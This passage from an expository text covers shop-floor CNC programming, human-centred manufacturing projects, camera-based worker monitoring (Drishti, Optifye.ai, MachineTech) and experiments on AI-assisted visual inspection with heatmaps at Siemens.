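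Programming at the machine divides the work between the operator and the control. Suppose an operator has a steel bar 50 mm in diameter and must turn one end down to 40 mm. The operator fills in blanks on the screen for the diameter, length and material, picks a tool and sets the depth of each pass. At 2 mm a pass, the control works out three passes, which reduce the bar to 46, 42 and then 40 mm. It also calculates how fast to spin the bar, which is 1,000v/(πd) turns a minute for a cutting speed of v metres a minute and a diameter of d millimetres. At 150 metres a minute, that is about 955 turns a minute at 50 mm and 1,194 at 40 mm.

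If the bar is long and begins to vibrate, the operator can change the depth to 1 mm, and the control recalculates the path as five passes. With coded commands, somebody would have had to rewrite the coordinates of each pass. The operator writes no coordinates but still chooses the tool, depth, speed and how to clamp the bar.

Those choices draw on experience that is hard to put into a program. Rose (1991), in *Der Wert der Erfahrung für qualifizierte Facharbeit mit CNC-Maschinen*, a study of the value of experience in skilled CNC work, describes how German machinists pictured the finished part, then worked out the order of clamping and the tools before entering the data. One compared this to watching a film. They sometimes ran the program slowly first, with the tool held just clear of the metal. During cutting, they listened for a full, steady sound, which meant that the speeds were right.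 The enclosures around CNC machines muffled that sound, and opening them increased the risk of an accident. A machine designed for skilled operators therefore had to let them perceive the cut as well as write the program.

### Engineers and social scientists

Rosenbrock's team included social scientists from the design stage. One of them, Lisl Klein, recalled that the engineers already knew about Taylorism, the separation of planning from manual work that Frederick Taylor promoted as scientific management, and wanted to counter its effects. The two professions therefore shared a goal, but Klein found that many of their difficulties came from timing. Engineers have to settle the structure of the software early, while social scientists can say little about a job until there is something for a worker to try. She thought that prototypes, simulations and systematic tests of alternatives were the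 best basis for working together.

The team also disagreed about how much the software should propose, a dispute that became known as the "blank table debate". The question was whether the operator should start with an empty table of machining steps or one that the computer had already filled in. A completed table saves time, and the operator can still change any line. But an operator who mostly approves the computer's plans gets less practice in making them.

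A larger project faced the same difficulties. In the second half of the 1980s, ESPRIT, the European Community's information technology programme, funded project 1217 to build a human-centred system for a whole factory, from drawing to scheduling to cutting. *The Social Shaping of Technology and Work* (Rauner, Rasmussen and Corbett, 1988) describes how the project's social scientists tried to give the engineers definite goals to design for. They rated jobs on six dimensions: control over time, freedom to move about, contact with other people, responsibility, use and growth of skill, and control over stress. For time, the most restrictive rating described a worker tied to the rhythm of the program. The middle rating described a machinist who could improve a CNC program within the planning office's schedule. The least restrictive described a workshop that organised its own time and took part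 in planning production.

Engineers found it hard to picture a system from criteria like these, so the social scientists added scenarios of a working day at each level. Rauner and colleagues also wanted future users in the design team, but Rosenbrock had doubts. He argued that workers would know less about the technical specifications than the engineers, and that what suits one operator may not suit another. He also noted that a laboratory has no piece rates or production deadlines, and that people may work differently because researchers are watching. Rauner and colleagues accepted these objections but proposed involving users for several years instead of holding one or two meetings. They also conceded that specialists might compromise between human-centred and conventional aims and end up with something that harmed the users.

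### What the European project built

ESPRIT 1217 had nine partners in three countries and £3.8 million of European Community funding over three years. Danish teams worked on design software, German teams on production planning and British teams on the control of machines. Cooley's employer, the Greater London Enterprise Board, coordinated the work. Cooley hoped to replace what he called "American Technology" with a distinctively European technology suited to small and medium-sized firms with highly skilled workers. At the start of the final year, *The ESPRIT Project* (Murphy, 1989) still described the aim as making the best use of human skill in harmony with leading-edge computerised manufacturing.

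The partners built a working prototype. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, it ran on personal computers linked by a factory network and used existing software wherever possible. At Rolls-Royce's Leavesden plant, the team demonstrated a group of lathes with overhead loading equipment and a shared controller. A second demonstration, at the Selectro factory near Portsmouth, applied the principles to a small unit making electrical connectors. In Bremen, the partners showed scheduling software for the shop floor and a module that let people sketch a part by hand, discuss it and send the result to a design program.

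CORDIS states that the demonstrations proved the approach flexible and robust, but gives no figures on output, cost or skill to support this. It also reports that a first installation required significant changes to a company's organisation, culture, training and finances. These changes help to explain why the complete system was hard to sell, since a firm had to make them before it saw most of the benefits.

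Six partners, including Rolls-Royce and the cable maker BICC, expected to market products or services from the project in 1990. Human Centred Systems Ltd later appeared at a BICC address in the CORDIS entry for another European project, so there was some commercial follow-up. Nothing suggests that sales came close to those of the controls ordinary machine builders already offered.

### Conversational controls

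Early NC controls read their instructions from a tape each time they made a part. The microprocessor, a computer processor on a single chip, made it practical to give each control its own memory. According to ETSU's *Numerical Control Programming*, the control could then read a tape once and store the program, and machine builders could add a keyboard for entering programs at the machine. With a screen as well, the operator could answer prompts about the part instead of writing code, a method known in the trade as conversational programming.

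Roch, Wiles and Hadley (1981) patented a milling machine control of this kind, now associated with the American company Hurco. Their original US application, filed in July 1976, already covered a microprocessor, a screen and programming by the operator at the machine. The Japanese builder Mazak introduced its Mazatrol control in 1981, and Mazak's *Machine Tools CNC* calls it the world's first conversational system. The 1976 application makes that claim doubtful, although it doesn't show when a product went on sale.

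Some builders in West Germany backed workshop programming at about the same time. According to Wissert's history of NC in the country, *Einführung der numerisch gesteuerten Werkzeugmaschinen in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2023), they did so in the second half of the 1970s, as soon as microprocessor controls appeared. This made CNC economical even for small lathes and milling machines. The shops that used such machines often made only a few copies of a part, so an office programmer would have been a large expense for each job.

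None of this required the builders to share Cooley's aims. Corbett (1996), in *The Development of user-centered advanced manufacturing technology*, surveyed makers of CNC machines in Britain, Germany and Japan and found that they held similar, essentially technology-centred views despite serving different customers. Corbett had worked on the human-centred projects himself, so he may have held the makers to a high standard, but he also knew what a different view would have looked like.

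A skilled machinist can use the prompts on a conversational control to plan a part quickly, but a manager can also use them to put a less skilled person on the machine. Motion and Mechatronics' *G-Code and Conversational*, a trade article, recommends Mazatrol because "operators at virtually every level" can enter the data. How a firm uses the prompts depends on how much the control automates and whom the firm hires. Cutting Tool Engineering's *Hurco Control* reports that shops use conversational programming for one-off parts, simple two-dimensional work and the fixtures that hold parts in place, but often keep conventional code for complex shapes.

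### Shop-floor programming in West Germany

In West Germany, public money and commercial interest both supported machine tools designed for skilled operators. During the 1970s, according to Rose, most people there still expected offices to plan and program production, partly to cope with a shortage of skilled workers. But German firms, like American ones, ended up putting skilled workers at the machines to improve the office's programs, and the office and the shop floor lost time sending corrections back and forth. In the 1980s, the federal government's manufacturing research programme helped develop workshop-oriented programming (WOP), which used graphic dialogues that suited the way machinists thought about a part.

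Unlike its British counterparts, the WOP project also produced a cost comparison, which counted the programmer's time, the workstation, the trial run and the machine time. For new programs, WOP cost clearly less than even the best office methods, and programs that took 15 to 20 minutes to write were cheaper to produce in the workshop. The study was part of the effort to develop and test WOP, so it was not a neutral trial. Still, it gave managers a reason other than job quality to adopt WOP. A WOP centre in Berlin then brought users and vendors together to extend the software to other shop-floor tasks (Hohwieler and Metzler, 1992).

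By the end of the 1980s, more than 70 per cent of West German capital-goods firms with CNC machines had programs written in the workshop. This is the best evidence that the division of labour had changed on a large scale, but the figure doesn't show what share of programs were written there, and the person writing them could be a supervisor. Rose reports that programming by operators or workshop supervisors was most common in small firms. Large firms had long production runs and many machines already served by a programming office. They mostly kept the office, though some were starting to give the work to self-managing groups.

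The method also relied on skills that neither software nor subsidies had created. Using German machine building as their example, Böhle and Milkau found in *Computerised Manufacturing and Empirical Knowledge* that manufacturing based on workers' skills had many advantages for companies over Taylorist organisation and automation. Practical knowledge, such as a feeling for machines and materials, remained important. In Britain, Chiles found that companies which had used NC to deskill the shop floor had shrunk dramatically. Deskilling may have hurt their business, or companies in trouble may have cut back on skilled labour.

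### How far the earlier choice was reversed

The reversal was partial. Many small and medium-sized firms moved programming out of the office by buying controls from commercial builders, but record-playback did not return and machines still ran on coded instructions. Cheaper computing contributed more to this change than worker-centred design did. Hurco's patent application and the first German workshop controls came before the UMIST lathe, and conversational controls had been on sale for years when ESPRIT 1217 was still building prototypes. The public projects in Germany probably sped up adoption by improving the software and showing that it was profitable, but builders had already chosen that direction.

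Cheap microprocessors did not by themselves move programming to the shop floor. The machines at Lynn had built-in computers, but managers locked them. Once microprocessors had removed the cost advantage of programming offices for simple parts, where programming was done depended on whether a firm had people who could program at the machine and was willing to let them. Rosenbrock and Cooley were right that the technology allowed either arrangement, though few firms bought the systems they designed to prove it.

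It also became easier again to change where programming was done. The German woodworking-machinery group HOMAG began developing its woodWOP software in the early 1990s, when offices or outside programmers often wrote the code for such machines. According to the trade lexicon Höchsmann, this kind of software at first brought programming back to the machine, because the operator usually had the know-how. As its functions grew, planning offices started using it too.

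## Software and cameras that measure work on the line

Operators of early NC machines could slow the cut with a dial, which gave them some control over their pace. Software connected to the machine now lets a manager follow that pace part by part from an office. In *Talking Shop*, Myers (2021) studied one such product for 31 months, both at its vendor and at a small, family-owned machine shop that used it. She calls the product and its vendor MachineTech and the shop MetalWorks.

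### Monitoring in a machine shop

MachineTech compared each machine's output with a goal that the shop's engineers had set. A tablet on the machine showed the part, the number made so far, and the current and average cycle times (the time it takes to make one part). Machinists had to type in how many parts they had scrapped and why a machine had stopped, though many didn't. Managers had a dashboard with breakdowns by shift and records of past jobs, which machinists could not look up for themselves.

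The most common complaint was about colour. The whole face of the tablet turned green, orange or red to show progress towards the goal, and everyone on the shop floor could see it, as could the engineers and managers in a glass-windowed office next door. A night-shift machinist said that many of his colleagues turned their tablets away in the first weeks. Myers watched another machinist enter the scrap from an entire production run in a field meant for one day's figure. His tablet went from green to red, and a few minutes later the operations director came over to ask what had happened. The machinist said this was why people were sensitive about putting in real numbers. Many machinists found the cycle times useful, though, and a younger one liked the colours because they showed him when he was behind.

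For the first fifteen months, a machinist with a complaint had to tell a manager, who could raise it in a regular video meeting with the vendor's customer support representative. This worked for a problem with shifts. The software logged people out at 3.30 pm, the official end of the first shift, even if they stayed until 4, and people who came in at 5 am could not log in until 7. The operations director disliked the feature too, and the representative fixed it by merging the two shifts into a single 24-hour one. This had the unforeseen side effect that, at the end of a full first shift, the tablets showed machinists as only about halfway to their goal.

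Managers passed on the complaint about colours as news of how machinists were taking to the product, but they didn't ask for a change, and the software had no setting for changing the colours anyway. Instead, they talked about more training to remind machinists why the data mattered.

Then MachineTech hired a new head of product design, who asked a colleague how many customers he had visited. He had visited none, so they went to see one the next day. Over the following ten months the product team visited MetalWorks twice, at the change of shift, and asked machinists what they would add or change. Two wanted data from earlier shifts to help them work out why a run was going badly. Others described how a red screen made them feel. The next version let machinists look up past jobs by product or order number, which was useful in a shop that made some parts only once every few years. It also reduced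 the colour to a bar along the top of the tablet.

These changes gave machinists more information and a less humiliating display, but managers still had a brightly coloured screen showing the live status of every machine. The changes did not help machinists who objected to real-time tracking itself. Any problem that didn't come up during the visits still had to go through a manager.

MetalWorks had the same workers, managers and employment practices in both periods, so these can't explain why the vendor dealt with the colours only in the second. Myers (2024) concludes in *Triadic Technology Configuration* that relations between managers and workers explain only some of the outcomes, and that the vendor's dealings with its users explain the rest. In terms of the three levels of choice, the plant could change a setting, but only the vendor could rewrite the product.

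Changes to the software also reach other plants. *When Big Brother is Benevolent* (Myers, 2023) describes how the developers limited the influence of managers who pushed back, for example at firms with less progressive cultures, and released the new features anyway. A machinist at one of those firms could therefore benefit from a conversation in another company's factory. A vendor could also send every customer a stricter version in the same way. Monitoring software can be changed after installation in ways that a 1950s NC machine could not, but the vendor holds much of the power to change it.

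MetalWorks is a favourable case. Managers and machinists already got on fairly well, and the vendor counted the shop among its more successful customers. The improvement also depended heavily on one new employee at another company, so machinists elsewhere have little reason to expect the same.

### From video to a cycle time

Machine tools can report when they start and stop, but manual assembly produces no such signal, so firms traditionally timed it with a stopwatch. Raja Shembekar, a vice president at the car-parts maker DENSO, complained that an engineer standing behind a worker with a stopwatch skews the data and gets only a snapshot, as Demaitre reported in *DENSO, Drishti join forces to apply computer vision to productivity* (2020). A camera fixed above the bench can time every cycle on every shift, and head-mounted cameras can supply data for similar efficiency reports.

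The process starts with ordinary video, often about 30 frames a second. In a step called pose estimation, a neural network, which is a program trained on labelled examples, marks the positions of the worker's wrists, elbows and shoulders in each frame. A second network matches the pattern of positions over a few seconds to an action it has learned, such as picking up a screw or pressing a connector into place. Some systems skip pose estimation and recognise the action directly from the images. Both designs produce a list of actions with the time of each.

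The software then divides the list into cycles. If each cycle begins when the worker takes a new housing from a rack, the cycle time is the time between one pickup and the next. At 30 frames a second, a gap of 1,740 frames is 58 seconds. The software can also compare the actions with the standard sequence and alert the operator to a missing screw before the product moves on. It stores the cycle times, often with the video, and plots them against a target on a dashboard.

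Some errors in this process look exactly like slow work. If a colleague leans in front of the camera and the network misses one reach for the rack, the system records two 58-second cycles as one 116-second cycle. On the dashboard, the worker seems to have stopped for a minute. The video would show the error, but only to people who have access to it.

### Station records and personal records

None of these steps requires the system to identify who is working. Whether the system works as process improvement or as surveillance depends on whether managers file the data by station or by person, how long they keep it, whether they may use it for discipline and who sees it.

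Filing records by station protects workers less than it seems to, because anyone with the shift roster can work out who stood at station 12 at ten o'clock. To keep the records anonymous, a plant has to separate them from the roster or combine several shifts before anybody sees the results. Who has access also matters because it affects how the records are used. An operator who gets an alert can correct the mistake at once, and an engineer with a week of cycle times can move a badly placed bin, but a supervisor with a live ranking of operators can do little with it except tell somebody to work faster.

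An engineer investigating yesterday's stoppage needs yesterday's video. A year of footage adds little to that investigation, but it would help a manager build a case against a particular worker. Some firms rule this out by promising not to use recordings in disciplinary hearings.

Vendors have begun to advertise such limits. Fabrico, which promotes camera-based production monitoring, recommends pointing cameras at the process and away from workers, partly because European rules on monitoring employees are becoming stricter. VIDIZMO's *Works Councils, Worker Privacy and the No-Discipline Commitment* warns that a project may stall for a year, or be quietly sabotaged, if workers first hear about it after the firm has chosen the vendor and approved the budget. These sales documents are poor evidence of what plants do, but they suggest that vendors see workers' resistance as a commercial problem.

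The limits also differ in how easily a firm can abandon them. Management can open the dashboard to supervisors or withdraw its promise about discipline without buying anything, but it can't bring back video it has deleted. Where workers can't enforce a promise, a short retention period probably protects them better than a policy on use.

### An example with a shortage of parts

In an invented example, the target at one station is 60 seconds a cycle. A worker completes eight cycles in 58 seconds each, but two take 110 seconds each because the parts run out and she has to wait. The ten cycles take 8 × 58 + 2 × 110 = 684 seconds, so her average is 68.4 seconds. A dashboard that lists workers by their averages shows her as 14 per cent over the target.

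The station's record of the same ten cycles shows eight just under the target and two far above it. In both of the long cycles, the parts bin is empty and the worker's hands do not move for 52 seconds, so somebody needs to refill the bin sooner. If the night shift has the same gaps at the same station, the worker can hardly be the cause.

A manager who sees only the personal average is likely to choose the wrong remedy. The two waits add 104 seconds that the worker can't shorten. To average 60 seconds, she would have to do her own part of each cycle in (600 − 104)/10 = 49.6 seconds, about 14 per cent less time than she takes now. If the bin were full, she would average 58 seconds without working any faster. A colleague at a well-supplied station who takes 62 seconds in all ten cycles ranks above her, despite missing the target each time.

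A vendor could improve the personal average by subtracting the time a worker spends waiting. But the software can subtract only the delays whose causes somebody has trained it to recognise, and the rest still count against the worker.

Prasad Akella, who founded the camera company Drishti, made a similar point about shortages in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Power to the people*. When a line has problems with the flow of materials, he said, "there's nothing a human being can do". One of his customers found a different hidden cause at a plant in Dhankot, India, according to Assembly Magazine. Managers had concentrated on the station they thought was the bottleneck, but Drishti's video showed that a worker elsewhere had to reach across his body with his right arm in every cycle, and the twisting tired him. A ranking of operators would have shown that he was slow, but not why. Within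 minutes of watching the video, the team had ideas for rearranging the station.

### Drishti and Optifye.ai

Akella led the General Motors team that developed the first collaborative robots, which work next to people, and then founded Drishti in California in 2016. DENSO opened its factories to Drishti while the technology was still experimental, and announced in February 2020 that it was using the system at several North American plants. Drishti put a camera at every station and sold customers an archive of the video and an analysis of it.

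Drishti said its mission was "to extend human potential". Operators saw feedback on their own work within seconds, and Akella compared them to quarterbacks who review the video of an interception. He also suggested that feedback could add "a bit of gamification" and give workers a beat to follow. But the company did not reject comparisons between individuals. Akella told Demaitre that managers often don't know who will turn up on a given day and must decide where to put people. "Who's more nimble or faster?" he asked. Managers can use a record of who is more nimble or faster to give people suitable jobs, but they can also use it to decide whom to dismiss.

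The International Federation of Robotics reported in *Silicon Valley Pioneer “Drishti” wins IERA Robotics Award 2022* (2022) that manufacturers using Drishti had cut defects by up to 50 per cent in three months, raised throughput by 15 per cent on lines they had already optimised, and cut training time for new workers by up to half. Drishti's press release *During 10-week Trial Deployment, Lean Manufacturer HELLA Sees a Significant Cycle Time* reports that HELLA, a car-parts maker, increased throughput and reduced cycle times in a ten-week trial. These results come from the vendor and its customers. The "up to" figures describe the best site, and without similar lines that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the software and how much from the attention engineers paid to the line during a trial.

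Drishti no longer sells its product as an independent company. In September 2024 Apple notified the European Commission that it had acquired assets and hired employees from Drishti, as Boyce reported in *Apple reports acquisition of Drishti assets, staff to EU regulators* (2024). The deal reportedly dates from 2023. 9to5Mac's *Apple wants to replace 50% of iPhone final assembly line workers* (2024) summarises an investigation by The Information and presents the deal as part of a programme to cut the number of workers on final iPhone assembly by as much as half over several years. heise online's *Apple wants to automate iPhone production*, based on the same investigation, adds that video surveillance of production had increased.

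Neither article explains how Apple used Drishti's software, so the purchase doesn't prove that a coaching tool became a tool for replacing people. It does show that a tool's original purpose does little to limit how a new owner can use it. Detailed video of people assembling a product can help an engineer make a station more comfortable or choose which movements to automate.

Optifye.ai, which used much the same technique, launched in early 2025 and became notorious within days. Its founders, Kushal Mohta and Vivaan Baid, were computer science graduates whose families run manufacturing companies. They had backing from Y Combinator, a Californian firm that funds and trains start-ups. Mohta and Baid's *AI Performance monitoring for factory workers* called the shop floor a black box in which each supervisor is responsible for more than fifty workers. Optifye's cameras counted the pieces made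 at each workspace and sent the totals to a dashboard, so the owner would no longer have to rely on the production head, who "never has the incentive to say production looks terrible". The text lists benefits for the owner, the production head and the supervisor, but none for the workers.

In February 2025 the founders acted out a use of the dashboard in a video. One of them, as the boss, sees a workspace at 37 per cent efficiency and calls its occupant "Number 17". The worker, off camera, says it has been a rough day. The boss pulls up a chart and answers, "More like a rough month!" 404 Media's *Y Combinator Supports AI Startup Dehumanizing Factory Workers* reported on the skit under a headline that needs no summary, and Gazetteer SF's *Y Combinator backtracks from controversial AI factory surveillance startup* collected jokes about optimising sweatshops. Y Combinator quietly removed the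 video from its account on X, according to Gizmodo's *Watch This Startup Pitch Dystopian Sweatshop-Monitoring Software*. The demonstration also has an entry in a public database of AI incidents, the OECD's *Controversial AI Surveillance Demo Sparks Backlash* (2025). (The OECD is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries.)

The removal of the video is the only documented consequence. *Optifye.ai*, a copy of the company's Y Combinator directory entry, lists the company as active and still describes a system that monitors workers and reports their performance to supervisors. The copy is undated, so it is weak evidence that the business survived, but it shows no sign of a redesign.

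The two products measured similar things but gave the measurements to different people. Both recorded output by station, and both companies promised to find the causes of delay. Optifye even wrote in its launch text that a supervisor can use the system to fix problems in the line, but in the founders' demonstration, nobody asks whether Number 17 had run out of parts. Drishti gave the operator a screen and the engineer a video to study, which made it easier to find causes unrelated to effort. A plant could still have used Drishti's archive the way Optifye's fictional boss used the chart, since the cameras would have recorded much the same thing.

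### Curtains around a production line

Much of the case for such systems assumes that a factory performs better when managers can see more of it. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) tested this assumption at a mobile phone plant in southern China that employed 14,000 people and could make up to two million devices a week. Managers could see across floors as long as several football fields, workers' hat colours showed their roles, and whiteboards and computer terminals displayed each line's output and quality.

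Bernstein first sent in three students, all born in China, to work as ordinary operators. Only three senior managers at the plant knew who they were. During breaks the students went to an isolated office and dictated what they had seen, and in eleven working days they gathered about 800 hours of observation. They found that operators hid things from managers, including better ways of doing the job. Workers experimented with other methods, then returned to the official one when somebody important came by. Hiding things took effort that could have gone into making phones.

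In the five-month experiment that followed, Bernstein hung curtains around four of 32 production lines, chosen at random. Output of defect-free units per hour on the curtained lines rose by 10 to 15 per cent compared with the open ones. Managers could no longer see the workers' movements on the curtained lines, but the factory still measured what each line produced.

Bernstein attributes the gain to privacy, which let workers try out improvements, solve problems on the spot and avoid distractions. The experiment can't separate these effects, and four lines in one factory are a small sample. The curtains may also have raised morale by showing that management was listening, although that effect would probably have faded over five months. The people watching were managers on the floor, and a camera might affect workers differently because it is always present but doesn't distract them by walking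 past.

Still, the result suggests that more detailed observation does not always improve output. Observation gave these workers a motive to make the information worse, as it did at MetalWorks, where machinists who feared a red screen had a reason to withhold their scrap figures. The curtained lines also suggest a compromise in which a firm measures a group's output but leaves its members some privacy about how they achieve it.

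Counting each worker's output can cause a different problem if the firm counts only some of what it wants. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports a field experiment in Chinese factories where managers observed only the quantity that workers produced. The researchers hired inspectors to check quality in secret. When the factories began to pay for quantity, workers produced more at the expense of quality. The experiment changed workers' pay as well as what managers measured, so it doesn't show that counting alone has this effect. But it suggests that quality could fall at a plant that ties bonuses to a camera's count of pieces and has no equally good measure of defects.

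### The employers' case for monitoring

Employers also have reasons other than speed to monitor work. The Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Video on the Factory Floor* says that many problems arise from a combination of the product's design, the process and what the operator does. A person watching would often spot the cause, but no plant has enough people to watch everything all the time. The article argues that workers and managers both gain if productivity, quality and safety improve together. The American think tank ITIF makes a broader case in *How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience* (2025). It wants governments to speed up the testing and adoption of workplace technology while limiting its harmful uses.

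Safety is probably the strongest argument for measuring work on the line, because workers suffer most of the harm from accidents, and it is also the argument that least requires personal records. Voxel's *3 Common Myths About Computer Vision in Workplace Safety*, written by a company that sells safety cameras, recommends reporting findings such as a higher rate of awkward postures on the third shift instead of individual scorecards. It describes a unionised factory in the American Midwest where the union fought the cameras at first, but endorsed them after learning that the system had no facial recognition and reported only combined safety data. Near misses then fell within six months. Voxel doesn't name the factory, so outsiders can't check the story, but the terms of the agreement are plausible.

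Quality control needs detailed records of individual units. If a customer returns a faulty brake, video of its assembly can show the manufacturer whether the assembler fitted every screw. The video may also clear a worker who was wrongly blamed. The firm can find it by searching for the unit's serial number, without calculating the assembler's average speed.

Training is harder to separate from personal data, because a new employee learns faster from a recording of her own mistakes than from the station's average. Akella wanted Drishti to help an average worker become almost a master craftsman as quickly as possible. But a worker can learn from her recording without her supervisor keeping a copy. MachineTech's later version moved toward this by giving machinists the history of their own jobs, though managers kept their access.

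The case for monitoring is therefore good for many particular uses and much weaker for a general record of everyone's pace.

### How common such software is

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries for *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). It asked about fifteen uses of algorithmic management, its term for software that does all or part of a manager's job. Some uses give instructions, such as setting schedules. Others monitor workers, for example by recording their speed, location or fatigue. The rest evaluate workers by setting targets, keeping leaderboards, and rewarding or punishing performance.

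| Share of managers whose firms have the tools | Any tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The American figures are very high, with more than three-quarters of managers saying that their firms had at least ten of the fifteen tools. This seems to contradict ITIF's claim that American adoption of workplace technology has stagnated, but the two sources are probably counting different things. ITIF looks at emerging technologies, while the OECD counts any software that allocates shifts or records working hours, whether or not it uses AI. The OECD survey also wasn't limited to factories, so it doesn't measure how many assembly lines have cameras that time each worker. It does show that managers in most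 of these countries already have some monitoring software, which a camera system would extend.

Firms were more cautious about punishment than about measurement. Across all six countries, 14 per cent of firms had tools to sanction poor performance, and 23 per cent had tools to reward good performance. The lower figure may understate the risk to workers, because a manager can read a dashboard and then discipline somebody without software made for the purpose.

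Sixty per cent of managers who used the tools thought that their own decisions had improved. Nearly two-thirds also had at least one concern. The most common, at 28 per cent, was that nobody was clearly accountable for a wrong decision. Twenty-seven per cent could not follow the software's logic, and the same share thought it did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health. These managers use the tools to manage others, so they are unlikely to exaggerate the harm.

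Almost two-thirds of firms reported consulting workers or their representatives, although consultation can mean anything from a negotiation to a meeting after the purchase. In every country, cost was the main reason firms gave for not using any of the tools. Staff resistance came second everywhere except the United States, where managers more often mentioned a lack of skills.

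## AI that inspects parts and advises operators

A plant can also point its cameras at the product instead of the worker. Many factories still do visual inspection by hand, with people checking each part for missing, wrong or damaged components, which is tedious and tiring. Software can do much of this checking, and how much judgement the inspector keeps depends partly on what the software shows.

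### From a photograph to a verdict

One common inspection method needs no pictures of defects. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, used it on printed circuit boards from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. They started with 200 photographs of faultless boards, fifty of each of four types. The software calculated how closely the photograph of each new board resembled the faultless ones, comparing patterns in the images instead of weighting every pixel equally. The researchers scaled the result to a quality score from 0 to 100 and treated any board scoring below 90 as probably defective.

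Because the method only compares each board with what a good board looks like, it can flag a kind of defect that nobody has seen before. It can also wrongly flag a good board because of dust or a change in the light. Other systems use a neural network trained on labelled photographs of good and defective parts, but a factory that makes few defective parts has few to photograph.

With either method, somebody has to choose the cutoff. Raising it from 90 to 95 would catch more defects but reject more good boards. At 90, the Siemens model rejected 3 of 172 good boards and passed 2 of 28 defective ones.

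The plant can let a machine reject every board that scores below the cutoff, or it can show an inspector the score and let her decide. It can also show her a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks where the board differs most from a faultless one. The same model can support all three options, so the vendor and the plant choose between them.

Automatic rejection is less attractive than those error rates suggest, because defects are usually rare. Suppose one board in a thousand is defective and the model makes mistakes at the same rates as in the test. Out of 14,000 boards, 14 are defective. The model flags 13 of them, along with about 244 good boards. A plant that scrapped every flagged board would throw away almost nineteen good boards for each bad one, so it has a reason to pay somebody to check the rejects. But an inspector who checks only the rejects will miss the one defective board that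 the model passed.

### The experiment at Siemens

In the summer of 2021, Senoner and colleagues tested whether a heatmap helps experienced workers judge boards. They recruited all 56 workers available on one shift and gave them 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 photographs. Everyone saw the quality score and a picture of a faultless board for comparison, and a randomly chosen group also saw the heatmap.

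The study excluded six people who ran out of time, one who approved every board and one who did far worse than the rest. This left 48 workers, who had 13.8 years of experience on average and made 9,600 assessments in total. Of these, 22 had only the score and 26 also had the heatmap.

| | Workers with score alone | Workers with score and heatmap | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
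| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards that a worker approves and the share of defective boards that she rejects. Someone who approved everything would judge 86 per cent of these boards correctly but would score only 50 per cent on this measure. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.3 to 12.0. It made no significant difference to speed, and both groups took about five seconds a board.

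The figures for wrong predictions are based on only five mistakes by the model, and every worker saw the same five. The 26 workers with heatmaps got 126 of their 130 decisions about these mistakes right, while the other group got 95 of 110 right. With so few mistakes, another set of boards might give quite a different result.

Most of the gain came from the 195 boards on which the model was right. Workers who saw only a score wrongly overruled the model on about thirteen of these on average, compared with fewer than three for workers who had a heatmap. The heatmap mainly stopped people from rejecting good advice, presumably because they could look at the marked spot and see whether anything was wrong. The result is weaker evidence that heatmaps help people catch a model's mistakes.

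An early choice about what to show inspectors on the screen could affect whether a plant later thinks their job is worth keeping. On its own, the model made five mistakes in 200 boards, while workers who saw only its score made about thirteen each. A manager who had bought the score-only version might reasonably conclude that the inspectors were making things worse and switch to automatic rejection. Workers who saw heatmaps made about three mistakes each, and 73 per cent of them beat the model.

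The factory experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show how well these workers would have done unaided. Senoner and colleagues included one when they repeated the task online with people who had no relevant experience. Average balanced accuracy was 72.4 per cent without AI, 81.4 per cent with the score alone and 87.6 per cent with both the score and the heatmap. Even with the heatmap, these people did much worse than the model alone, which suggests that the Siemens workers' experience mattered.

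Five of the six factory workers who ran out of time had only the score, so excluding them could have distorted the comparison. But with all 56 people included, the gain was 8.1 points, slightly more than in the main analysis. A bigger problem is that 14 per cent of the photographs showed defective boards, more than inspectors would normally see, and people may search less carefully when they rarely find anything. Siemens also funded one of the researchers, though they state that the funders had no control over the study.

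In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 79.1 to 83.8 per cent, again partly because people followed correct predictions more often. But radiologists with a heatmap overruled only 50.8 per cent of wrong predictions, compared with 57.7 per cent without one. The heatmap had helped people at Siemens catch the model's mistakes, but it did not help radiologists do so on this harder task.

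### Over-reliance and misleading highlights

Over-reliance means following a system's advice even when it is wrong, often because the user has stopped checking it. A heatmap could reduce over-reliance by giving the inspector something to check, but it could also lead her to look only at the coloured area and miss a fault elsewhere.

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld note in *How does correct and incorrect explainable artificial intelligence affect visual search?* that people in some studies followed false explanations. Their article *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* uses two simulated inspection tasks to examine how the effect of highlights depends on whether the classification and the highlighted area are correct. This is a better way to study misleading highlights than the Siemens experiment, where the model was almost always right, but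 a simulation can't reproduce the experience of people who have inspected the same products for years.

A highlight can also mislead when the prediction is correct. With many neural networks, a separate method estimates which parts of the image influenced the result, and that estimate may be wrong. According to *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), most papers on industrial inspection show that a heatmap marks a sensible region without checking whether those pixels drive the prediction. One simple check is to cover the marked region with a grey square and see whether the score changes. If the score barely changes, the heatmap is a poor explanation.

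Nobody appears to have repeated the Siemens experiment in another factory, and more recent results from other kinds of work are less encouraging. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested different ways of presenting AI advice for high-stakes decisions. Visual explanations slightly improved people's ability to rely on the AI only when it was right, but the change was not statistically significant. People still tended to follow wrong advice.

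*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at questions on which a model had low confidence. When participants saw the model's two candidate answers, they adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time if it was correct and 61 per cent if it was wrong. These questions were unusually hard, and the model got 76 of the 122 wrong, so the rates don't apply directly to circuit boards. But they suggest a risk in the plausible plan of sending a person only the cases in which a model has low confidence.

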